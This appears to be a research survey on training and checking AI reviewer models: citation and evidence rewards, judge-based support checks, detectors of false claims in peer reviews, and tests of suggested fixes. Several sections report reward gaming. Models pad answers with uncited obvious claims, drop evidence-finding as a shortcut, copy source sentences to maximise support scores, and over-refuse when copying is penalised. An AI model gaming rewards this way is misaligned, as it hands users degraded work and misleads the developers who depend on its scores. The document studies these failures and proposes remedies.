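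#### A judge model in DR Tulu

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, used a judge model to train an agent that writes long, cited answers to research questions. Their citation reward has two parts:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of citations that resolve

A citation resolves if its number matches a stored source passage. For F1, the judge rates how well the cited text supports each claim (1 for fully, 0.5 for partially and 0 for not at all) and whether the text is relevant (1 or 0). The support rating serves as recall and the relevance rating as precision, so F1 is zero if either is zero.

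The table gives the reward for an answer in which every citation resolves and every cited passage is relevant.

| How well the passages support the claims | Average F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 1 | 1.0 |
| Partially | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0.4 |

An answer whose citations are all real but support nothing therefore gets 40% of the possible reward. If a developer used this formula for review comments, the comment about the validation set could earn 0.4. Claims without a citation get full marks if the judge decides they don't need one, so a model could also raise its average by adding statements too obvious to need a source.

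DR Tulu's citations improved with reinforcement learning, with precision rising from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6 on a benchmark of scientific questions. But the citation reward may not be the reason. When Shao and colleagues split a training run into one branch with the reward and one without it, the two branches performed about equally well. They attribute the agent's gains mainly to its rubrics, which they updated throughout training.

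Later work has kept this kind of reward anyway. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a weight of 0.2 to citation quality and 0.5 to a rubric written for each question in the reward for a similar agent.

#### Approved evidence in Veri-R1

*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains models to check factual claims, using a reward that does not rely on a judge model. A model searches for evidence, decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and lists the passages behind its verdict. A program compares the list with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

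The evidence reward is the number of passages that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either. A correct verdict adds 2 points, but if the evidence supports or refutes the claim, the model gets both points only if it found all the approved passages. It gets 1 point if it found more than half of them and none otherwise. Correct formatting adds 1 point, so the maximum is 4.

Suppose the annotators marked four passages, and the model reaches the right verdict but cites three of them and one irrelevant passage. The two lists share three of five distinct passages, so the evidence reward is 3/5, or 0.6. The verdict earns 1 point because the model cited three of the four marked passages. Correct formatting adds 1 point, for a total of 2.6. If the model had cited only one of the four, its correct verdict would have earned nothing.

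Without this link between the verdict and the evidence, one model began to find complete evidence much less often after about 60 training steps, which He and colleagues interpret as a shortcut. The model partly recovered but never caught up with the version that had the link. When the team removed the evidence reward instead, the model's evidence score rose for about 40 steps and then declined.

Finding the right evidence remained difficult after training, particularly in science. On SciFACT, a set of scientific claims, the trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the right verdict and exactly the right passages for 11.4% of supported claims and 14.8% of refuted ones, up from 2.1% and 2.5% before training.

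This kind of reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it requires an answer key, which peer review rarely has. The passages that Basch and colleagues linked to reviewers' comments come closest, but they only cover criticisms that people had already made, so they can't show which passages a reviewer model should cite when it finds a new problem.

### When support rewards lead to copying

A model rewarded for making supported statements can score well by copying sentences from its source without adding any judgment, because the source almost always supports them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, using models that answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model classified as supported.

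Training with GRPO raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on this reward from 87.1 to 98.9, but its score for including the correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. After training, the model copied 72.8% of its text from the passages, up from 38.8%, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14.

The obvious remedies caused other problems. Penalizing copying reduced it to 11.8%, but the model then refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. A penalty that kept the model close to its starting point held copying steady, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%.

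Pham and colleagues solved this by scoring each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it, and it contains something that the question alone doesn't establish. GRPO then compares sentences instead of whole answers, because comparing whole answers can reward a copied sentence for the good sentences around it. In samples from the original models, among sentences whose probability it changed, ordinary GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of those that were supported and not copied.

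With the new reward, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of those sentences that were supported rose by 46%. These are medians for four models, each tested on five question sets.

The method needs some changes for peer review. A quotation in a review is supposed to be an exact copy, so a developer shouldn't penalise it, but shouldn't give it credit for support either. The developer should instead test the reviewer's own claim, such as "the test data leaked into training". A developer could also test whether the judge accepts the comment after seeing only the paper's title and abstract. If so, the comment may fit many papers, like the borrowed comments in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

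### The support check

A support check tests whether the passage cited in a comment supports the criticism, given the rest of the paper. Recent work on reviews includes parts of such a check.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Sol the full text of a paper and a numbered list of weaknesses from a review. The model labels each weakness as supported by the text, contradicted or already addressed by it, or impossible to settle from it. The third label is useful because the model doesn't have to guess when the text is inconclusive.

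This prompt tests the criticism but not the quotation. A true criticism with an irrelevant quotation would pass. A judge that sees only the quoted passage can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a comment quotes "we report results from a single run" and asks for more runs, but an appendix already reports five. The passage supports the criticism, while the full paper answers it. A complete check therefore has to ask two questions:

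- Does the cited passage, read with the text around it, support the criticism?
- Does anything else in the paper contradict or answer it?

Some comments don't need a supporting passage. Under the rubric in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026), the judge first decides whether the comment requires evidence. A comment that the paper lacks a human evaluation may not, since there is no sentence to quote. The judge checks whether any evidence is fabricated or misrepresents the paper only if evidence is necessary. The judge is also supposed to consult a human review of the same paper when making the first decision, and a new submission won't have one yet.

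#### Cost

A text search takes almost no compute, but checking whether a quotation supports the criticism requires a judge model. The papers in the *ProReviewer* test set average about 15,000 tokens. If a training step uses eight reviews of one such paper, with ten comments each, there are 80 comments to check.

| How the judge receives the comments | Calls | Tokens of paper text to read |
|---|---|---|
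| One comment at a time, with the full paper | 80 | 1,200,000 |
| All ten comments from a review, with the full paper | 8 | 120,000 |
| One comment at a time, with a 500-token passage | 80 | 40,000 |

Showing a judge only the quoted passage takes the least computation, but the judge can't find an answer that is in the appendix. A developer could check every comment this way first, then send only those that pass to a judge with the full paper. Judging many comments in one call also saves computation, but the judge then has to keep more claims separate.

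#### Errors that pass from the judge to the reviewer model

If the judge accepts a false criticism, training rewards the reviewer model for it. The judge and the reviewer model will make some of the same errors. The judge can misread a table with merged headings just as the reviewer model did, especially if both receive the same faulty text from the PDF. Even with access to the paper, the judge may lack the background in the field to reject the comment about the validation set, which requires knowing what a validation set is for.

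Human checks suggest that judge models can miss unsupported statements. Annotators working with Pham and colleagues found that the share of unsupported sentences from one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 33.2% to 24.8% after training with the new reward. A judge model's rates on the same collection of questions were lower, at 27.9% before training and 17.4% after, though the two measurements may not cover exactly the same sentences.

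A model trained against one judge can also adapt to what that judge scores highly. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward didn't always do best on outside benchmarks, and they suspect that differences between the judges are part of the reason. Pham and colleagues therefore measured their results with human annotators and with checkers they had not used in training. A support check for reviewer models also needs a judge that was not used in training.

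Developers can test the support check before training by adapting the method of Liu and colleagues. They would collect comments whose quotations people had judged to support the criticism, replace each quotation with another real sentence from the same paper and run the check again. Both versions would pass a quote check. If the support check also accepted many of the replacements, its results would depend on the presence of a quotation rather than its meaning.

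## Can false claims about a paper be caught when nothing is quoted?

A reviewer model can misdescribe a paper without quoting it. Its review can contain a wrong number, a claim that the method loses to a competing method the authors never tested, or a request for an experiment that is already in the appendix. A quote check has nothing to search for in such comments, so a checker has to identify each claim about the paper and compare it with the text.

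People make these mistakes too. One reviewer in *HalluPeer*, a benchmark of false claims in reviews, asked why a threshold was set at 0.5, but the paper sets it at 0.2. Another wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3, but it used Phi-2. A third quoted the paper but wrote "minimax" instead of "maximax", then said the paper contradicted itself. That change is small enough to pass most similarity thresholds.

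### Claims that something is missing

A checker can confirm that "Table 2 reports an accuracy of 91.2%" from one passage. To confirm that "the paper has no ablation study" (an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter), the checker has to search the whole paper, including the appendices. A single passage describing such a study would refute the claim.

A search tool that returns the few passages most similar to a comment is therefore a weak test of whether something is missing from a paper. Suppose 100 comments each say that an experiment is missing, and 30 of them are wrong. The table shows what happens if a checker accepts every claim for which the search finds nothing.

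| Chance of finding an experiment that exists | Wrong claims caught | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 94 | 24 (26%) |
| 80% | 24 | 76 | 6 (8%) |
| 90% | 27 | 73 | 3 (4%) |

A search that finds the right passage 20% of the time is barely better than accepting every claim. The best method in Basch and colleagues' experiment had about that success rate on comments that didn't name a passage, although not all of those comments were about missing content.

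Searches fail partly because authors use different words. They may call an ablation a "component analysis" or report it only as extra rows in a table. Shortening the paper also loses information. The *TADDLE* system replaces each appendix subsection with a summary of at most 500 tokens. One of its examples is a review that says a method does not extend to multi-class classification when the appendix has a section on that. A summary would probably mention a whole section, but it could easily omit an extra baseline in a table.

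A developer can save work by starting with a keyword search, since one relevant passage is enough to settle the question. If the search fails, a judge model can read the full text section by section, answering one narrow question about each, such as "does this part report an ablation study?" The checker should then return either the passage it found or a list of the parts it read, and mark any figure it couldn't read as "could not check". Partial matches will still need judgment, for instance when the reviewer asked for three components to be removed and the paper reports removing one.

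### Separating factual claims from opinions

A checker can't use a paper's text to verify an opinion, such as that its contribution is "modest", so it first has to separate factual claims from opinions. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims in a way that could help, although it predicts who wrote a review and does not test whether the review is true.

A language model splits each review into individual claims and sorts them into five groups: restatements of the paper, evaluations, suggestions, questions, and remarks on the broader context, such as whether the paper suits the conference. The system drops the restatements and contextual remarks, compares the other claims with AI-written reviews of the same paper, and combines the result with statistics about the wording.

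A fact-checker would need the suggestions and questions as well as the restatements. In one of Duarte and colleagues' examples, the model complains under suggestions that a definition is missing and that the paper introduces an abbreviation twice with conflicting definitions. Both complaints are factual claims about the paper, and the first is a claim of absence. Questions can also rest on false premises, as the one about the threshold of 0.5 does.

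The system identified 91.2% of AI-written reviews and mistook 0.66% of human ones for AI-written. Neither figure measures whether a review's claims about the paper are true. Duarte and colleagues also found that different AI models tend to make similar points about the same paper, while human reviewers differ more. If two reviewer models make the same criticism, their agreement may therefore be weak evidence that the criticism is true.

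*Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* makes a further distinction, between false evidence and unexpected evidence. In this system, a human reviewer supplies a judgment, such as "the evaluation is weak", and a model writes a comment to support it. The reviewer then checks the evidence with three labels:

- **Hallucination:** whether the model made the evidence up.
- **Match:** whether it is the evidence the reviewer would have used.
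- **Sufficiency:** if it is different evidence, whether it still supports the judgment.

Suppose the human reviewer had the paper's single dataset in mind, but the model's comment cites a lack of error bars. If the results do lack error bars, the model's evidence differs from the reviewer's but may still be enough to support the criticism. A checker that compared the comment only with the human review would wrongly count it as an error.

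Six people tried the system in 81 interactions. They accepted the first comment in 72.8% of cases, accepted a revised one in 11.1% and rejected the comment in 16.1%. These figures measure satisfaction, and a participant could have accepted a comment without noticing a false detail.

### Planting false claims in human reviews

To test detectors on a large scale, the *HalluPeer* team created false claims by altering human reviews. Their data cover 12,000 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and 38,063 reviews. The procedure has four steps:

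1. Split each review into sentences and label what each sentence discusses, such as novelty or evaluation.
2. Choose a suitable error from a list of 205 types. A wrong number, for example, can only go into a sentence that contains a number.
3. Have a language model rewrite the sentence with that error and keep its style.
4. Have a language model compare the two versions, and discard the rewrite if it means the same as the original.

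The last step confirms that the meaning changed, but it doesn't compare the new sentence with the paper, so some sentences labelled false may be true.

Detectors had to decide whether a whole review contained a false claim or whether a single sentence was false. The team scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Detector | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
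|---|---|---|
| Four existing fact-checking systems, highest score | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2, with instructions only | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Existing systems were built for tasks such as checking a summary against a short source. To check a review, they must pick out a false claim from among legitimate criticisms, and the evidence may be spread across a long paper.

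GPT-5.2 did poorly on whole reviews because it flagged too many of them. It caught 89% of the altered reviews, but its precision of 0.55 implies it also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. The reviews average about 27 sentences, so even a detector that wrongly flags only 5% of true sentences would flag about 75% of error-free reviews at least once (1 − 0.95^27), if its mistakes were independent.

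Access to the full paper helped only a little. The team gave Qwen3-32B, without fine-tuning, either passages found by keyword search or the full paper. With the full paper, its score on whole reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26 under one prompt and from 0.22 to 0.27 under another, but fell from 0.24 to 0.23 under a third.

The fine-tuned models' high scores may partly reflect how the team made the data. A language model wrote every false sentence and people wrote the true ones, so a detector could score well by recognising machine-written prose. The scores barely changed when two other language models rewrote the sentences, which suggests the detector doesn't depend on one model's style. It could still depend on features that all three share. The team also truncated training inputs to 4,096 tokens, much shorter than a typical paper, so the models can hardly have learned to search whole papers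 for missing experiments.

### Detecting real errors

Testing detectors on mistakes made by human reviewers avoids the problem of machine-written errors. Two experts compared 1,161 human reviews from NeurIPS 2024 with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found false claims in 20 reviews (1.7%). The *HalluPeer* team then ran several detectors on the same reviews. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

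| Detector | Faulty reviews flagged (of 20) | Other reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, instructions only | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, instructions only | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, instructions only | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The fine-tuned model found every faulty review, with a false-positive rate of 252/1,141, or 22.1%. But because faulty reviews were so rare, only 20 of its 272 flags were right:

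20 / (20 + 252) = 7.4%

An editor who checked every flagged review would read about 13 sound reviews for each faulty one. Because the sample had only 20 faulty reviews, the true detection rate could be as low as about 86% (the one-sided 95% lower bound, 0.05^(1/20)).

The share of correct flags depends on how common errors are. If the detector performed the same way and 10% of reviews contained a false claim, about a third of its flags would be right. If 30% did, about two thirds would be right. A detector could therefore be more useful on reviews from an error-prone model than on human reviews, but this test included no machine-written reviews.

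Claude Opus 4.7 missed three faulty reviews but raised only three false alarms. *HalluPeer* suggests using the fine-tuned detector as a first screen and leaving the final decision to a person or a stronger model. The stronger model would then not need to check 889 of the 1,161 reviews, although it might still miss the same three. Claude's result also weakens the case for fine-tuning a small detector, at least where a developer can afford to run a strong model on every review.

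Most flags seem to be wrong, although some of the 252 counted as false alarms may be errors that the experts overlooked. In a separate check of 200 flagged passages, experts confirmed only 11 errors (5.5%). The confirmed errors varied in importance. One reviewer got a word wrong in a method's name, while another said that a figure showed only the addition of a single object when it also showed objects being removed and backgrounds changing.

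#### When the exaggeration is the authors' own

Some false alarms occurred because reviewers repeated exaggerated claims from the paper. Suppose the authors write that their method "eliminates" errors, but their results table shows a few. A reviewer objects, "The authors claim to eliminate errors, but Table 4 shows otherwise." A detector that compares "eliminate errors" with the table will find a contradiction and flag the reviewer's correct objection as false.

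The reviewer's sentence makes one claim about what the authors wrote and another about what the results show. A checker should test them separately, first looking for the authors' claim in the text and then comparing that claim with the table. If the reviewer has paraphrased the claim, the checker needs a judge model to find it.

Blame is harder to assign when a reviewer repeats the paper's exaggeration as fact, for example by writing in a summary that the method eliminates errors. The sentence is false, but it accurately reports what the paper claims. A label such as "claimed in the paper but not supported by its results" would distinguish this from invention.

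### Giving the checker tools

*TADDLE* checks machine-written reviews for six kinds of defect, including factual errors, hostility, bias and unhelpful criticism. A coordinating model takes the review and the paper's abstract and selects which of four tools to use. One of them, VERIFY, compares the review's claims with the paper's main text, references, appendix summaries and figure descriptions.

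VERIFY labels each problem as a factual error, an unsupported assertion or a careless omission, and gives a confidence score and a quotation from the paper. A person can use the quotation to check VERIFY's finding, and a program can test whether the quotation is genuine. VERIFY can also search outside literature, though the whole system makes only about four such searches per 100 reviews. A small fine-tuned model then combines the findings of all the tools into a verdict.

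The main test used 90 reviews of ten ICLR papers. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 wrote all the reviews, and the team instructed it to play nine types of reviewer, six of them bad in a particular way. Experts judged 28 of the reviews deficient. The system classified 90.0% of reviews correctly and caught 74.8% of the deficient ones, or about 21 of the 28, with two false alarms. Flagging nothing would have been correct for 68.9% of reviews. Longformer, an older and much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, classified 83.3% correctly and caught 52.9% of the deficient ones, but the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

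These results don't clearly show how well the system finds false claims in particular. Removing VERIFY lowered the overall F1 score from 0.82 to 0.74, but removing the tool for bias and tone lowered it more, to 0.68. The experts also found factual errors hard to label. When two of them rated the same 90 reviews, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.38 for misreadings of the paper and 0.19 for overlooked evidence, although the second figure comes from very few cases.

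Turning off the outside searches lowered accuracy by nine percentage points, or about eight of the 90 reviews. At its usual rate, the system would make only about four searches for all 90, so losing them can hardly explain the whole drop. Checking each review took about 160,000 tokens and 11 minutes, which would be slow for a training run that has to score thousands.

### Error rates in deployed reviewing

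The largest deployment with published results was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system used GPT-5 and cost less than $1 per paper.

GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering topics such as correctness and evaluation, and could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second model screened the finished reviews for problems such as revealed identities, but it didn't have the papers, so it couldn't detect false claims about them.

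In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated their agreement with statements about human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than the human ones for accurately identifying technical errors. But respondents also agreed more strongly that the AI reviews contained technical errors of their own (by 0.22 points) and wrong or unhelpful suggestions (by 0.11 points).

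The AI reviews therefore seemed better at finding mistakes but also somewhat more likely to make their own. However, this evidence comes from ratings rather than counts of mistakes, and an author may call a criticism wrong because it is unwelcome. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

Factual errors and misreadings were among the five most common complaints in written comments about the pilot. In early tests, GPT-5 had misread equations and tables when it received only the PDF. Biswas and colleagues therefore added a text version made by an optical character recognition model, but some respondents still reported such errors.

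Citations of outside work were much more reliable. Biswas and colleagues checked all 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen AI reviews with a commercial tool, then inspected the doubtful cases by hand. Every cited work existed, and the only error they found was one wrong venue. Web search and an instruction to cite only published work probably helped. The researchers did not check whether each work supported the point it was cited for.

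The team also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. This test measures only missed errors, so a system that made many false complaints could still score well.

The available figures don't allow a direct comparison with human reviewers:

| Reviews | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews from NeurIPS 2024, in *HalluPeer* | Share with a false claim about the paper, according to experts | 1.7% |
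| DeepSeek V3.2 reviews, in *TADDLE* | Share with a misreading of the paper, according to experts | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 reviews at AAAI-26, in Biswas and colleagues | Agreement that the review contains technical errors, compared with human reviews | 0.22 points higher |

The 17.8% comes from reviews that the model mostly wrote under instructions to review badly, so it isn't a natural error rate. The 1.7% could be too low if the experts missed errors. The *ActReview* audit found unsupported criticisms in about 3% of the final model's outputs, but it counted individual criticisms, and a full review contains many.

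Longer reviews also have more chances to contain a false claim. In Duarte and colleagues' data, AI reviews contain an average of 32 claims and human reviews 23. If 1.7% of human reviews contain a false claim, about 2.4% of AI reviews would contain one at the same error rate per claim. In a fair comparison, experts would check random samples of claims from human and AI reviews of the same papers, without knowing who wrote each review.

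## How can a suggested fix be tested for feasibility and usefulness?

A review comment can quote the paper accurately, identify a real weakness and still recommend work that wouldn't help the authors. The checks described so far compare a comment with the paper's text. A suggested fix usually involves something that doesn't exist yet, such as a new experiment or proof, so the text alone isn't enough to tell whether it would work.

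Take the earlier example of a paper that reports a gain of 0.4 points from a single training run, which could be luck. A detailed suggestion for dealing with this can be worthless in four ways:

| Problem | Suggestion | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot be done | "Pretrain the 70-billion-parameter base model again with five random seeds." | The authors downloaded the base model and own one machine with eight GPUs. |
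| It is technically invalid | "Train with five seeds and report the run that scores highest on the test set." | Choosing the best run on the test data adds luck instead of measuring it. |
| The paper already contains it | "Train with five seeds and report the standard deviation." | An appendix reports exactly this. |
| It would not resolve the weakness | "Add a table of all training settings." | The table would help others repeat the experiment, but it wouldn't show how much results vary between runs. |

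A scorer that looks for steps, settings and numbers could rate all four about as highly as a sound suggestion.

### Valid and actionable fixes in a blind study

*ActReview* had two annotators familiar with machine learning reviews rate suggestions for 100 cases without knowing which system had written them. The annotators scored the technical soundness of each fix from 0 to 2 and separately recorded whether it included a concrete step that authors could carry out.

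| System | Fully valid and actionable (share of all outputs) | Invalid (share of actionable outputs) | Average validity (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 18% | 1.70 |
| GPT-5.1 with a fixed output format | 55% | 11% | 1.64 |
| *ActReview* after fine-tuning | 61% | 20% | 1.67 |
| *ActReview* after reinforcement learning | 74% | 10% | 1.71 |

The two percentage columns have different denominators, and an actionable fix with a validity score of 1 counts as neither valid nor invalid.

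Average validity hardly differs between the systems, so the reinforcement-trained model's higher share must come mostly from concreteness. If the averages use the annotators' final ratings, GPT-5.1 wrote 82 to 85 fully valid suggestions, of which 27 to 30 were too vague to carry out, while the reinforcement-trained model wrote 79 to 85, of which 5 to 11 were too vague. The team doesn't claim that its model has better scientific judgment than GPT-5.1.

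The share of actionable fixes that were invalid also fell from 20% to 10% after reinforcement learning, but the difference is only five to eight outputs and could be chance. The annotators gave the same validity score in 76% of cases before they settled their disagreements, which shows that this judgment is hard even for people who know the field.

### Common errors in the proposals

A second group of 175 cases, which the team also used to count errors in diagnoses, gives more detail. The counts in brackets are calculated from the reported percentages, and one output can have several errors.

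| Error in the proposed fix | GPT-5.1, fixed format | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, fixed format | *ActReview*, fine-tuned | *ActReview*, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment is unsuitable or cannot test the claim | 2.86% (5) | 4.00% (7) | 5.71% (10) | 3.43% (6) |
| Information needed to carry it out is missing | 15.43% (27) | 16.57% (29) | 17.14% (30) | 15.43% (27) |
| One possible fix is presented as mandatory | 5.71% (10) | 10.29% (18) | 19.43% (34) | 17.14% (30) |

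Unsuitable experiments were rare. Missing information was much more common, even though every system in this comparison wrote fixes in a format for stating what to change, where and how.

The *ActReview* model presented one option as mandatory three times as often as GPT-5.1. This was its most common error, appearing in 30 of the 49 outputs with any technical error. As a result, authors might spend weeks on an experiment when they could have narrowed a claim instead. The problem was already there after fine-tuning, and the team suspects that training on revision plans encourages it. A reviewer model can avoid the error by stating the goal separately from the method: "Show how much the results vary between runs, for example by training with more seeds."

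The team also tested whether the fixes would resolve the weaknesses. Independent reviewers read the papers without seeing the original reviews or replies, identified a weakness in each case and wrote down what a sufficient fix had to achieve. Two annotators then rated the models' comments from 0 to 2. For resolving the weakness, the reinforcement-trained model averaged 1.70, compared with 1.51 for the fine-tuned model, 1.39 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5.1. For technical correctness, it averaged 1.66, almost the same as GPT-5.1's 1.64.

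Writing down what the problem needs before reading the suggested fix is a good safeguard, because a plausible suggestion can otherwise influence the annotator's answer. However, nobody carried out the fixes, so the ratings are predictions.

### Authors' replies as evidence of what can be done

Authors' replies to reviews, known as rebuttals, help show whether a suggested fix is feasible, because authors know their own data and budget. If they ran an experiment in response to a comment, it was feasible for them.

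Wu and colleagues used this to rank comments. They matched 75,542 parts of reviews with the replies to them, and GPT-5 sorted the replies into five categories, listed here from the strongest sign of an actionable comment to the weakest:

| What the authors did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Made a concrete revision | 44.3% |
| Gave a specific plan for one | 10.0% |
| Made a vague promise | 2.7% |
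| Defended the paper without changing it | 41.1% |
| Deflected or reframed the comment | 1.8% |

They then paired comments on the same paper and topic whose replies fell into different categories, and trained their model to prefer the higher-ranked comment. Human ratings of actionability rose from 3.28 with fine-tuning alone to 3.46, a statistically significant gain, but ratings of helpfulness barely changed.

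*ActReview* bases each suggested fix on the authors' reply to the review, which GPT-5.4 used as a guide when rewriting review comments for training. In a human audit of 500 rewrites, 84.8% were acceptable. The most common fault, found in 13.6%, was suggesting a fix that the reply did not clearly show the authors had made or offered to make.

#### Weaknesses that authors can answer

Data drawn from rebuttals favours problems that authors can solve. The *ActReview* benchmark includes a case only if the reply contains a concrete revision, so it leaves out unresolved disputes about novelty and flaws that no revision could repair. Such data therefore provides little training in recognising when a paper has no good fix, and little test of whether a model can do so.

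In Wu and colleagues' data, authors defended their paper without changing it in reply to 53.5% of comments about theory but only 16.4% of those about presentation. Pairing comments on the same topic prevents a request to redraw a figure from outranking an objection to a proof, but a request to define a symbol in the proof can still outrank the objection that the proof is wrong.

A defence without changes is also ambiguous. The reviewer may have been right and the authors stubborn, or the paper may already have contained what the reviewer wanted. Deng and colleagues looked for mistakes in human reviews by examining disputes between authors and reviewers, using the senior reviewer's summary to settle them. They found an error this way in 36.76% of reviews, and most of the disagreements came from misunderstandings or overlooked details.

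An author's promise to make a suggested fix is weaker evidence that the fix is feasible and useful than the completed work. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automating research, cites an audit of ICLR 2025 papers. Authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper in their replies to reviewers and left about a quarter unfulfilled in the final version. Missing experiments were among the most common unfulfilled commitments. Some of those experiments may have proved infeasible, while others may have seemed less urgent once the paper was accepted.

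Authors have a reason to please the people who judge their paper, so they may run a suggested experiment even if it isn't worth doing. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) examined 50 submissions for which reviewers had proposed specific ablations. In 41 of them, the authors accepted the proposals and added the experiments to their reply or to a later version. This suggests that reviewers mostly ask for ablations that authors can run, but it doesn't show how many of the results changed anyone's view of the paper.

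The *ActReview* team also looked at 50 difficult cases in which the authors' reply had not fully dealt with the weakness. Its model added to the authors' solution in 46% of cases, proposed a better one in 20% and introduced an unsupported one in 6%. In the remaining 28%, the team recorded the model as following a sufficient reply. That is hard to reconcile with choosing cases because the replies fell short, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

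### Benchmarks of experiment design

*AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can design ablations. Its 1,500 tasks come from 807 papers on language processing, with everything about the papers' own ablations removed. In each task, a model receives the remaining description and the name of one component, and must design an experiment to measure what that component contributes.

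Experts rated designs from 1 to 5 on importance (whether the experiment would reveal something useful about the component), faithfulness (whether it fits the paper's own set-up) and soundness (whether it is consistent and clear enough to replicate). GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge model, rated designs on the same qualities. The table shows averages over the three, and the judge's averages are calculated from its separate scores.

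| Source of the design | Experts' rating | Judge model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.80 | 4.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, the best model | 4.11 | 4.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest model | 3.28 | 4.39 |

The judge rated the best model level with the human experts, but the people rating the designs saw a clear gap. The two sets of ratings come from different samples of tasks, but Zhao and colleagues also compared judges with experts on the same designs. The best of 14 judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a correlation of 0.31 with the experts' overall ratings, out of a maximum of 1. Its correlation for faithfulness was higher, at 0.48. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better judges.

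The faults in the weakest designs overlap with the four kinds of worthless fix. Some designs contradicted the paper's set-up, required unavailable datasets or tools, or tested only part of the component. In 20 poor designs by GPT-4o, importance averaged 3.9, while faithfulness and soundness averaged 2.1 and 2.0. The model often picked a worthwhile question but proposed a bad way to answer it.

After experts gave feedback of at most 50 words on each design, GPT-4o's revisions scored 4.2 for faithfulness and 4.6 for soundness. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because unusually poor outputs tend to be followed by better ones. The test didn't include revisions made without feedback, so it can't show how much. Still, the size of the gain suggests that a little expert time can improve a design considerably.

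Abramovich and Chechik scored proposed ablations by comparing them with a list of known ones. In one of their two tasks, a model reads a full submission and proposes missing ablations, which a judge compares with those the paper's reviewers requested. In the other, the model reads the paper only up to the description of the method and has to propose the ablations the authors ran. Averaged over both tasks, the best system found 45% of the listed ablations.

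Comparing a proposed ablation with those in the paper can't show whether a new idea is valuable. Abramovich and Chechik inspected 105 proposals that GPT-5.4 had made for the second task and found that 58 matched an ablation in the paper. Of the other 47, they considered seven valuable and 40 poor, so it would have been wrong to reject or accept all the unmatched proposals. They leave the evaluation of new proposals to future work because it requires judging both relevance and feasibility.

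### Running the suggestions in code review

In software development, a program can often test a suggestion directly. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, built a benchmark called c-CRAB for tools that review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns a human reviewer's comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes on the version in which the developers fixed the problem.
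2. The review tool reads the pull request and writes its own comments.
3. A coding agent revises the code according to those comments.
4. A program runs the test on the revised code.

One pull request added a list of names, each limited to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a type of text field without that limit. Claude Code also noticed the limit, but suggested raising it to 400 characters or documenting it. A judge model decided that the two reviewers had raised the same concern, but the test failed because the coding agent had followed Claude Code's advice and kept a limit. The suggestion was concrete and easy to carry out, but it only postponed the problem.

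The four tools in the experiment each passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the 234 tests, and at least one tool passed 41.5% of them. A tool fails a test if it raises a different problem from the human reviewer, so these rates don't mean that most of the tools' suggestions were bad. Annotators judged 77 of 92 sampled comments useful.

Passing a test isn't conclusive either, because a capable coding agent can turn a vague comment into a good fix, and the tool then gets credit for the agent's work. The score also doesn't penalize unnecessary comments. On the 42 tests that run the code under review, Claude Code and Codex each passed 16, although Claude Code wrote 7.3 comments per pull request and Codex wrote 1.8.

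The other 192 tests (82%) inspect the code's text or structure without running it. The test in the example above checks for the name of the field type that the human reviewer recommended, so it would reject a different solution that worked equally well. The benchmark also covers only a small part of code review. Zhang and colleagues kept only 234 of their initial 1,313 human comments, mainly because many didn't describe a problem that a test could verify, or the coding agent couldn't fix the problem even with the comment as a guide.

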